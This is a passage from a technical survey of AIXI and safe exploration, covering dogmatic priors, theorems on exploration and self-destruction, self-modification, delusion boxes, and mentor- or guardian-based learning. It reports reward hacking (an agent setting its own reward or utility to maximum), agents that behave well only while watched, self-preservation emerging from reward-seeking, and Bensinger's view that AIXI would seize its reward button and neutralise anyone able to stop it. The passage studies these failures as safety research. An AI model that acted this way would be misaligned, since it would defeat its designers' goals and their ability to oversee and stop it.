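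The bursts are harmless if the agent can undo its mistakes. In a workshop where one of ten actions drops the anvil, a burst of 14 random actions has a 77 per cent chance of dropping it. An agent that drops the anvil can still be asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this weakness in the definition, but think it seems unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

### Priors that hold AIXI to any course

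AIXI's reluctance to explore means that it may never correct its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how far this can go. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ does while the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays 0 for ever. They then form a new mixture with a small number $\varepsilon$:

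$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a Solomonoff mixture, but for a different universal machine. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic. $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions for as long as the agent obeys $\pi$, so no evidence it sees in that time can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\nu$ keeps about 99 per cent of the weight throughout. Disobeying is then worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099, while obeying is worth whatever the ordinary mixture expects from $\pi$. AIXI obeys as long as obeying is worth more than 0.01.

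If the policy $\pi$ is never to touch one's own hardware, AIXI will refuse every upgrade, even one it has watched benefit a thousand other machines. If $\pi$ is to work for nine cycles and then drop the anvil, AIXI will drop it, provided that the expected value of doing so under the ordinary mixture is still above 0.01. Both agents are AIXI, and each chooses optimally under its own prior.

Requiring a universal machine to be close to some ordinary one does not reliably exclude such priors. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a program for the ordinary machine needs only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A translation in the other direction has to include a description of $\pi$, but that can be short too. Leike and Hutter think machines like this should count as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one, since requiring short translations only shifts the choice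 to the machine used for comparison.

They also construct an "indifference prior", which makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Each program on this universal machine begins with $m$ extra bits, which flip the agent's actions in a fixed pattern. The mixture gives every pattern equal weight, so on average the actions make no difference to the rewards. Dropping the anvil and leaving it alone therefore have the same expected reward. This prior is easier to dismiss as artificial, because if the agent lives a million cycles, even the shortest program must be more than a million bits long.

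Pareto optimality does not protect against bad priors either, because every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this by noting that any rival policy must act differently after some history. They build an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the original policy does and 0 forever if it does not. The rival earns less in that environment, so it cannot Pareto dominate the original policy, even if it earns more elsewhere. A policy of dropping the anvil at the first opportunity is therefore Pareto optimal, because some computable environment gives a permanent reward of 1 only to agents that drop it.

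### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

AIXI explores too little to meet either of Lattimore and Hutter's standards, but making it explore enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal would be fatal in a dangerous environment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

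An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to follow some computable plan for a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed chance of causing the event each time. It becomes inaccessible if these opportunities eventually stop. Applied to the agent's destruction, the theorem means that the agent is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation. They remark that staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves, so an agent without any such capacity can do very little in the real world. This depends on the agent's job, and they grant that a chess program that cannot destroy itself is not incapacitated.

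The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. An agent that already earns nearly the maximum forever has no reason to look for higher rewards. An environment whose rewards never exceed 0.9 satisfies the assumption, as long as the agent cannot rule out higher rewards in advance.

The proof compares two computable environments that are identical until the agent drops the anvil. In the workshop, an agent that never drops it earns at most 0.9 per cycle. In the other environment, dropping it gives a reward of 1 per cycle for ever. An agent that refuses has the same history in both environments, so it acts the same way in both, and in the second its value always stays at least 0.1 below the best available. An agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must close this gap,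 so it must eventually drop the anvil in both, even if a single drop is fatal in the workshop.

The argument also applies to an act the agent has already survived, since there is always another environment in which the next attempt leads to the permanent reward. The agent therefore repeats any computable plan without limit, as long as the opportunity keeps coming back. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7 per cent, and that chance goes to zero as the attempts continue.

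A weakly optimal agent behaves the same way if the opportunities take up a positive fraction of its time. This condition holds for an anvil within reach in every cycle, but not for a danger that appears only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because those cycles become too rare to affect the agent's average value.

The proof doesn't establish when the destruction will happen. It also doesn't rule out the anvil becoming inaccessible harmlessly, for example because a technician bolts it to the floor and the agent goes on with its work. But the conclusion holds for agents that researchers have defined. Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp all try everything in this sense, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must sometimes explore in ways that, by its own estimate, will probably lead to large losses or put it in danger.

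### Caution and thoroughness

An agent in the workshop faces an untried self-modification that leads either to the wreck or to the upgrade. A cautious agent that never tries it survives, but may earn 1 per cycle forever when it could have earned 2. A thorough agent will eventually find out what the modification does, and may be destroyed in the process. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a thorough agent will also install the upgrade unless the upgrade becomes inaccessible. Destruction would make it inaccessible, and the theorem does not ensure that the agent installs the upgrade first.

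Indirect evidence of danger may not stop the thorough agent from destroying its own computer. In the example with the falling crates, AIXI left the anvil alone because the law that blows disable all machines outweighed the law with an exception for its own computer by 32 to 1. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, with the same evidence and beliefs, draws one hypothesis at a time and acts on it. About one draw in 33 gives the exception, under which the best policy is to drop the anvil for a small extra reward. After 100 draws, there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent has dropped it.

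One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. An asymptotically optimal agent would have jumped to find out, but he thought flying was unlikely and did not try. It troubled him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

Mennen's conclusion that AIXI is no worse off than its competitors is therefore correct in the two-door case, but not by the standard of asymptotic optimality, where AIXI does worse than Thompson sampling or Inq. In a dangerous environment, however, an agent can meet that standard only by accepting its own destruction or incapacitation.

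### What AIXI needs from its prior

Mennen expected AIXI to act fairly reasonably in non-ergodic environments, given the information it has. Cohen, Catt and Hutter take a similar view. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, depending on its prior and observations, and they consider this reasonable in light of their theorem.

The defence is persuasive for an agent whose prior is reasonable. However, the dogmatic agent that drops the anvil after nine cycles also makes the best use of its information, as does one that refuses every upgrade. Bayesian reasoning ensures that AIXI's actions follow from its beliefs, but its beliefs about actions it has never tried come from the prior and from whatever evidence is relevant under that prior.

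Hutter noted in 2000, shortly after giving an early version of HeavenHell, that an agent could do well if it received enough information about the environment, in any form, during the first cycles. In the two-door case, the information might be a sign on each door labeling it "safe" or "trap". The signs alone do not solve the problem, because the agent could be in a world where they are correct or in one where someone has swapped them. The earlier proof also applies to these two worlds, so any policy still has at least a one-half chance of permanent loss in one of them.

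A prior can break the tie. If waiting in the hall gives a reward of 0.9 per cycle, AIXI opens the door marked "safe" only when it assigns honest signs a probability above 0.9, or odds of more than 9 to 1. The world with swapped signs must therefore take at least 3.2 bits more to describe than the world with honest signs. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition on only some universal machines.

For self-modification, the signs are what happens to other machines and the results of small, reversible changes to the agent itself. The prior has to make it likely that the agent's own computer obeys the same laws as other machines, so that seeing a few of them break is enough to deter the agent from a fatal act. The prior also has to make successful upgrades to other machines count in favour of upgrading the agent, or the agent will be safe but never improve. AIXI's definition guarantees neither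 property, so a designer who wants them has to build them into the prior.

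## Formal models of built-in self-preservation

A designer can put an instinct for self-preservation in the agent's prior, in the rewards it receives during training, or in its utility function, the rule it uses to score possible futures. V_V did not choose among these. According to V_V, people are born with a concept of being dead and expect low reward from it, and they learn from experience what can make them dead. An agent would need equivalents of both the inborn concept, with its low expected reward, and the learning.

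### Danger in the prior

In the example with the 1/6 threshold, AIXI avoids an untried act only if the hypothesis that it is fatal is less than 2.3 bits longer than the hypothesis that it is harmless. If the fatal hypothesis is ten bits longer, the designer has to shorten it by at least 7.7 bits to prevent the act, which multiplies the hypothesis's weight by about 205.

One way to add weight is a gentler form of the dogmatic prior from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Let $\nu$ be an environment that copies the ordinary mixture $\xi$ until the anvil hits the agent's computer, and pays 0 for ever afterwards. The new mixture is

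$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{4}{5}\,\xi + \tfrac{1}{5}\,\nu$$

As with the dogmatic prior, $\nu$ keeps its weight of one fifth for as long as the agent leaves the anvil alone. Dropping the anvil is therefore worth at most $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ per step, less than the 0.5 from leaving it alone. Giving $\nu$ this weight makes every other hypothesis only about a third of a bit longer.

This protection weakens as the agent's reward for staying safe falls. If that reward is 0.45 per step, the agent drops the anvil because 0.48 is higher. Leike and Hutter also remark that the threat of hell cannot deter an agent with a horizon of one cycle.

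Writing the program for $\nu$ is harder than assigning it weight. The program has to detect from the agent's actions and percepts that the anvil is about to hit the computer, so the programmer must already know that heavy falling objects destroy computers and what such objects look like through the agent's camera. The program would need a separate test to detect a magnet held near the memory.

The designer could instead choose a universal machine on which a general law takes fewer bits. In the example with the falling crates, the program containing the law that a heavy blow disables any machine was ten bits longer than the program without it. On a universal machine that makes this law eight bits shorter, the chance of harm starts at 20 per cent, and AIXI leaves the anvil alone even before it has seen any machine break. Later evidence can also strengthen or weaken the law, but not $\nu$. However,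 a law about blows does not cover magnets, overheating or a badly written line of code. A law that any change to a computer stops it working would cover all of these, but it would also predict that every upgrade stops the computer working.

### Training by punishment

Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, prefers to teach AIXI caution through rewards rather than change its prior. Hutter had suggested that a person press a reward button whenever AIXI does the right thing, and Xia adds a punishment button for moves towards danger. AIXI does not need to understand death, as long as it expects dangerous acts to reduce its reward.

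Bensinger replies that this is easier for some jobs than for others. An agent looking for a cancer cure can avoid cliffs altogether, but one that rescues mountain climbers has to work beside them, where a single wrong movement is fatal. He also doubts that the agent would learn to avoid dangers its trainers had not foreseen. Xia answers that Solomonoff induction is good at generalising, so an agent punished for each of eight deadly things should predict the ninth quite well.

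The punishments come from the trainers, so the agent learns to predict what they think is deadly. Suppose one hypothesis is that reward drops near anything that damages machines, and another is that it drops near anything the trainers recognise as damaging. Both fit the eight examples. If the ninth danger is a gas that corrodes circuits, and the trainers have never heard of it, they won't punish the agent for approaching it, and the second hypothesis will be correct. Better induction doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the agent more accurate about what its trainers will overlook.

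Xia's reply is stronger if the punishments serve as evidence rather than as a deterrent. A program that explains why the trainers react to anvils, magnets and volcanoes may be shorter if it contains a law that such things destroy machines. AIXI could then apply the law to its own computer, as it did after watching the crates fall. Bensinger expects AIXI to learn about its trainers eventually, but he thinks it would use this knowledge to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it.

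He also objects that small, temporary punishments do not teach an agent to expect a permanent loss. Suppose standing near the edge of a cliff has reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 per step, for at most ten steps at a time. If the agent has 1,000 steps left and suspects that being at the bottom of the cliff gives an extra 0.1 per step, it compares a loss of about 1 with a possible gain of 100.

Xia first proposes punishments that rise so steeply towards the edge that the agent would extrapolate to an infinite one. She withdraws this when Bensinger points out that even a tiny probability of an infinite punishment could then determine everything the agent does. Her revised series would lead the agent to extrapolate to a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn, which is 1,000 here if rewards go up to 1 per step. She concedes that avoiding this punishment might dominate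 the agent's behaviour. Bensinger adds that the trainers would rely on AIXI, an extremely good predictor, to predict a punishment that would never come.

The agent may also learn that the punishments stop when nobody is watching, as in the example of the trainer who leaves the room. Rewards for self-improvement have the same weakness. An agent rewarded for changes that look like upgrades learns which movements make people press the button, and these may not improve its program.

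### Xia's repairs to the hypotheses

Xia then proposes changing AIXI's beliefs by deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a sight that the programmer recognises as a sign of imminent death. Bensinger replies that deleting the programs that predict high rewards after a particular clock tick would be easy but would not help. To cover the signs of death, the programmer would have to list every sequence of camera images that might come just before it. Even a single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions.

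She next suggests running the agent in a simulated hell before giving it a body. The agent might then infer that it would return to hell if its body were destroyed, and so protect the body. Bensinger expects this false belief to cause other errors, because the shortest program for ordinary physics plus a hell may differ in unforeseeable ways from the shortest program for physics alone. Xia says induction would test and correct any such errors, but it could then correct the belief in hell too. The agent might work out that people once kept it in an unpleasant chamber, and that destroying its body would not send it back there.

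Xia's last repair gives the environment programs a third output symbol, 2, besides 0 and 1. She would delete every program that outputs anything else after a 2, so that the symbol behaves like death, or let programs halt instead. This is easy to define, but AIXI already has an equivalent in the environments whose probabilities add up to less than one. It still has no reason to expect the symbol after an anvil falls, because an agent that has never experienced its own destruction has not seen the two together. The programmer could write in the connection, but only for dangers they know about.

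### Three ways to value a modified agent

A utility function could in principle give a high score to any world where the agent's computer still works. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue thought that an agent with a utility function over its world model could find itself in that model, and that this would solve the problem of self-modelling. Another replied that they would not know how to begin writing a program that finds a copy of itself in a model of the universe, or a utility function that can score the state of an arbitrary Turing machine.

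Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, avoid this difficulty by scoring histories of actions and percepts. In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other chooses the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ or the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will use in the next step. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do. They compare three formulas for the value of an action:

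$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}\big] \qquad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}\big] \qquad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $u_t$ is the present utility function, $\pi$ is the present policy and $V$ is the value of what follows. A hedonistic agent uses $Q^{\text{he}}$, which scores the future with whatever utility function the agent will have by then. An ignorant agent uses $Q^{\text{ig}}$, which keeps the present utility function but assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions. A realistic agent uses $Q^{\text{re}}$, which also keeps the present utility function but predicts later actions from the modified policy.

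Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. One command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the program earns 0.5 per step by playing properly, and after using the command it would stop playing properly and earn nothing by its original utility function. Another command corrupts its policy, so it makes only useless moves from the next step on.

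| Agent | Value of changing nothing | Value of setting utility to 1 | Value of corrupting the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by setting its utility to 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may accidentally damage its own circuits. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, on every history it actually reaches.

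The proof for the realistic agent proceeds step by step. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly after some possible percept. The formula counts the actual loss from those bad actions, so keeping the initial policy would have a higher value. An agent that chooses optimally would therefore not adopt the worse policy, and the same argument applies at the next step. The utility function needs no special penalty for self-modification. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

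Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, so it plans in the ignorant way. Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reports the state of AIXItl's transistors, but this would not change how it plans. Everitt and colleagues note that even an agent whose world model includes self-modification can plan in the ignorant way.

V_V's successor hypothesis avoids part of this problem. Everitt and colleagues count a damaged program's output as the agent's own later actions, whereas under a successor hypothesis it comes from the environment. AIXI can then value the damage correctly even though it plans in the ignorant way, if the hypothesis has enough weight.

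A realistic value function doesn't supply that weight. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how, and they name learning about these consequences as an important next step. A realistic agent that puts the odds of the anvil being fatal at 1 to 1,024 also calculates a value of 0.5994 per step for dropping it, and so drops it. The theorem is about whether an agent would want to change itself for the worse, so it doesn't cover an agent that drops an anvil out of ignorance.

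The theorem also assumes that modifications affect percepts only through the modified agent's actions. Soares's Omega breaks this assumption because it inspects the code in Rob's registers before it pays.

### Small errors in choice and in knowledge

The theorem requires an agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens when its choices can fall short of the best value by up to $\varepsilon$. They prove that by step $t$, self-modification can reduce the agent's expected future value by as much as

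$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that this worst case is attainable up to a constant factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 1 at step 45, out of a possible 10. From step 67 on, it is the full 10. The cause is discounting. At the start, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts as less than 0.01, so an agent with this margin of error may accept a modification that ruins its later performance.

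Errors in knowledge do not build up in this way if the agent chooses perfectly. If its probabilities for the next percept are never wrong by more than 0.01, Tětek and colleagues' bound on the loss is about 1.65 out of a possible 10, and it stays the same over time. However, the probabilities must be this accurate after every history and for every action, including actions the agent has never tried. If an anvil is certain to disable the agent and the agent gives this a 0.1 per cent chance, it is wrong by 0.999. The bound is then about 18, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 10.

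### Survival as a by-product of reward

An agent may protect itself without a self-preservation instinct if it needs its program to collect reward. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code, so nothing can damage the hardware. The paper also gives the agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its percepts before it receives them.

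A reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1 forever. It does so at the latest when it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeker with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. In their special case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output 0. The reward-seeker then receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility and behave identically. The reward-seeker can still see the world's true state through the rest of its percepts, which lets it watch for threats to its code.

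This is good evidence that self-preservation can follow from an ordinary goal, but it applies to agents that already know the true environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume, without proving it, that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical in the limit. The results on AIXI's lack of exploration give a reason to doubt this. An agent that has not yet learned what destroys its code does not know to avoid it. An agent that does learn may still disappoint its designer, because it guards its code and its delusion box and neglects the task.

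Of the agents Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the delusion box. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the outside world from false percepts. It still protects its code because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid.

A direct instinct for survival can also make an agent less likely to survive. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which action 0 deletes the survival agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later began to make a backup copy of the agent's program, the agent would never find out.

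### The cost of caution

An instinct is most useful against dangers the designer did not foresee, but an unforeseen danger may look just like an upgrade. In the workshop, staying put earns 1 per cycle and the upgrade earns 2, so the instinct has to raise the probability of the wreck above one half to deter AIXI. AIXI then also refuses the change when it really is the upgrade.

Whether this is a loss depends on how common upgrades are. If nine out of ten such changes lead to the wreck, trying one is worth 0.2 per cycle on average, and refusing is clearly better. If only three out of ten do, trying one is worth 1.4, and the instinct leaves the agent worse off by 0.4 per cycle. Increasing every reward while keeping death at 0 is just as indiscriminate.

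Everitt and colleagues point out that a penalty in the utility function would be an easy way to prevent dangerous self-modifications, but it would also prevent a program from rewriting itself to run faster while behaving the same way. They think it may be hard to write a utility function that allows the beneficial changes and no others.

A broad instinct can also keep the agent from gathering the evidence it needs to tell good changes from bad ones. Holding a magnet to a fuse changes the agent's hardware, and so do the small disturbances that Wyeth would use to teach an agent about its computer. An instinct against all such changes rules out these tests unless the designer can define which changes are reversible. Everitt and colleagues note that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

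The agent can still learn from other machines if the instinct is a general law. Suppose it can fit a new module to its computer, and the instinct sets the initial probability of harm at 80 per cent. A fixed test like $\nu$ keeps the probability at or above 80 per cent, even if the agent watches a thousand other machines run better with the module. But if the instinct is a law that such modules harm any machine, each success elsewhere is an exception that takes extra bits to list. If each exception takes four extra bits, and a program in which the module harms only the agent's own computer takes five, the probability of harm falls to 22 per cent after one success and to less than 5 per cent after two. AIXI would then install the module, but only because someone had already risked another machine to test it.

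## Theorems and procedures for learning under a guardian

V_V's second remedy was a guardian that keeps the agent from harming itself until it has learned enough. The guardian can watch every action the agent proposes and block the dangerous ones, or it can wait until the agent asks for help and then advise it or act in its place. It can also let the agent try anything and restore it from a backup after each trial.

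A guardian that blocks the agent's actions has to recognise danger in advance, while one that acts in the agent's place only has to avoid dangerous actions itself. For example, most people have never deleted their computer's start-up code, but few could read an edit to that code and tell whether the machine would start again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think blocking is better if the guardian can recognise the risks, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but they believe the guardian can't recognise them in many complex environments.

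The two-door proof also doesn't apply when the agent has a knowledgeable guardian, because the proof requires the agent's history to be the same in both worlds. A guardian who knows which door is the trap behaves differently in the two worlds, so the agent can learn which world it is in before anything irreversible happens.

### Restoring the agent after each trial

A commenter on Soares's post proposed that the robot reload a backup after running each program that AIXItl writes, so that its registers always return to their previous state. This makes one part of the environment ergodic, because the agent can get back to its original code from any other code.

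Suppose that 99 out of 100 programs the agent might write are useless and that each trial takes ten steps. With the backup, the agent needs about 1,000 steps on average to find one that works. Without it, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of ruining itself in the first trial.

This works only if every program halts and none alters the backup. The reload must also preserve the agent's record of the trial, or the agent will forget the result and may try the same program again.

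The backup does not protect anything outside the registers. If the program drives the robot off a cliff or drops an anvil on the computer, there may be nothing left to reload. The environment might also tamper with the backup, so the commenter suggested letting the agent choose where to store it. If Omega demanded an empty register, for example, the agent could use a hard drive instead. An automatic check would then have to confirm that each program restores the backup.

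Many theorems about reinforcement learning assume a similar reset at regular intervals. Kosoy objects in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this assumption is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot unless a simulation can reproduce all the relevant details of the physical world.

### How reliable a blocking guardian has to be

The agent survives only if the guardian stops every fatal change it proposes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 fatal changes to itself, and the guardian has the same independent chance of stopping each one. If that chance is 99 per cent, the agent's chance of survival is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. If it is 99.99 per cent, the agent's chance of survival is about 90 per cent.

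An agent that makes only ten fatal proposals also has a 90 per cent chance of survival under the guardian that stops 99 per cent of them. Reducing the number of fatal proposals a hundredfold therefore improves the chance of survival about as much as making the guardian a hundred times more reliable.

The assumption of independence matters too. A guardian may stop every blow and every magnet but know nothing about corrosive gas. If ten of the 1,000 proposals involve the gas, this guardian also stops 99 per cent of the proposals, but the agent is certain to die if it makes all 1,000.

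### Mentee

The agents in the following theorems decide for themselves when to ask for help. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter follow their result on the dangers of thorough exploration with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It works as follows:

1. Mentee starts with one prior over all computable environments and another over a countable set of policies that the mentor might be following.
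2. In each step, it calculates how much it would expect to learn, about the environment and about the mentor, by letting the mentor act for the next $m$ steps. It does this for every $m$.
3. It defers to the mentor with a probability $p_t$ that rises with the expected information.
4. If it does not defer, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does.
5. It updates its beliefs about the environment after every step, and its beliefs about the mentor only when the mentor has acted.

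The probability of deferring is

$$p_t \;=\; \sum_{m \ge 1} c_m \sum_{j=\max(0,\,t-m+1)}^{t} \min\big(1,\; \eta\, G_m(j)/m\big), \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $G_m(j)$ is the information Mentee expected at step $j$ to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it defers. The inner sum covers the last $m$ steps, which gives the mentor a chance to complete a sequence of that length. Inq, an earlier agent from the same researchers, uses almost the same formula for exploring on its own.

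Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. They assume that Mentee's priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that both priors have finite entropy, and that Mentee's horizon does not keep growing. An agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn, so it must eventually stop expecting to learn much from the mentor. They give no rate for either result.

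The usual Solomonoff prior has infinite entropy, so Mentee needs somewhat different weights. Weights proportional to $2^{-2K}$ would work, but they make long hypotheses even less likely. Ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million instead of a thousand.

Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour has no such guarantee. Suppose the mentor works steadily in the workshop and never touches the anvil. Mentee learns to predict the mentor, stops deferring and plans by AIXI's rule. If it still puts the odds that the anvil is fatal at 1 to 1,024, it drops the anvil to gain an extra 0.1 reward per step. The theorem about value holds even then, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's present position, and a mentor who took over in the wreck would also earn 0 reward.

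A simulation tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee averaged more reward than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

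However, Mentee's prior gave every unknown square a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which is a form of built-in self-preservation. Under that prior, the expected reward for one step in an unknown square was about −7, so Mentee had a strong reason to stay out of them when the mentor wasn't leading it. The test therefore combined V_V's two remedies and does not show how Mentee would behave if its prior made traps unlikely.

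### Planning for the worst likely world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change the way the agent plans as well as the way it explores. The designer picks a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the agent repeats these steps:

1. It ranks its world models by their current weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total.
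2. It gives each policy the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and finds the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is 0, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

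In the anvil example, the harmless hypothesis has 1,024 times the weight of the fatal one, or about 99.90 per cent of the total. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the harmless hypothesis and drops the anvil. With $\beta = 0.9995$, it must also consider the fatal one. The worst-case value is then 0 for dropping the anvil and 0.5 for leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone.

AIXI tolerates only 2.3 extra bits in this example, whereas the pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.9995$ tolerates almost 11. Each halving of $1-\beta$ adds about one bit to the pessimistic agent's tolerance, which, unlike AIXI's, doesn't shrink when the possible gain from the act increases.

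The main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it that pays 0 for ever once $E$ occurs. Cohen and Hutter's bound, in a slightly simpler form, is

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ before the mentor has}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence before $E$ happens can change the relative weights of the two environments. With a large enough $\beta$, $\mu_E$ probably stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

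Here the designer does not have to write a program that recognises the anvil, as they would if they put the danger into the prior by hand. The model class already contains a version of $\mu_E$ for every event that a program can recognise within the class's limits on time and memory. Those limits may be generous, but the true environment must fall within them.

The required $\beta$ can be extremely close to 1. If $\mu_E$ takes 1,000 bits to describe, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-303}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that $\mu$ gains weight before the agent makes any decisions. This also raises the weight of $\mu_E$, and it can't change the ratio between the two. If $\mu$ ends up with nearly all the weight and $\mu_E$ takes ten more bits to describe than $\mu$, $\beta = 0.99999$ limits the risk to about 1 per cent.

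Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that its probability of asking goes to zero, if the real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's present position, and the theorems give no rates.

The drawback of this safety is that the agent treats good events the same way as bad ones. If nobody has installed an upgrade, installing it is an event that has never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably wait for the mentor to install it first.

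### Delegation with a finite list of hypotheses

Mentee and the pessimistic agent can consider every computable environment, but their guarantees about reward ignore what they lost in earlier traps. Kosoy proves a guarantee that counts those losses. The price is a much smaller class of environments, a finite list of $N$ hypotheses with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves in it. The algorithm goes as follows:

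1. Give all $N$ hypotheses equal weight, and divide time into intervals.
2. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to the current weights.
3. In each step, find the best long-run action under that hypothesis. Take it if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of doing the same in this state. Otherwise, let the advisor act.
4. Update the weights after every step, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.
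5. If the drawn hypothesis is discarded, take any action that passes the test in step 3 until the interval ends, and let the advisor act when there is none.

The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and must take an optimal action with probability above some fixed $\epsilon$. The test in step 3 works because no action that the advisor might take leads into a trap.

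Kosoy measures the agent's loss against the best possible policy from the first step. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average loss shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of times the agent delegates grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Increasing the agent's horizon from about 10,000 steps to 100 million therefore divides the average loss by ten and multiplies the number of delegations by ten.

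The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, roughly as $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so if we ignore the other constants, the bound is useful only for horizons longer than about $10^{12}$ steps. The designer must tune the interval length and the threshold to the chosen $\gamma$.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

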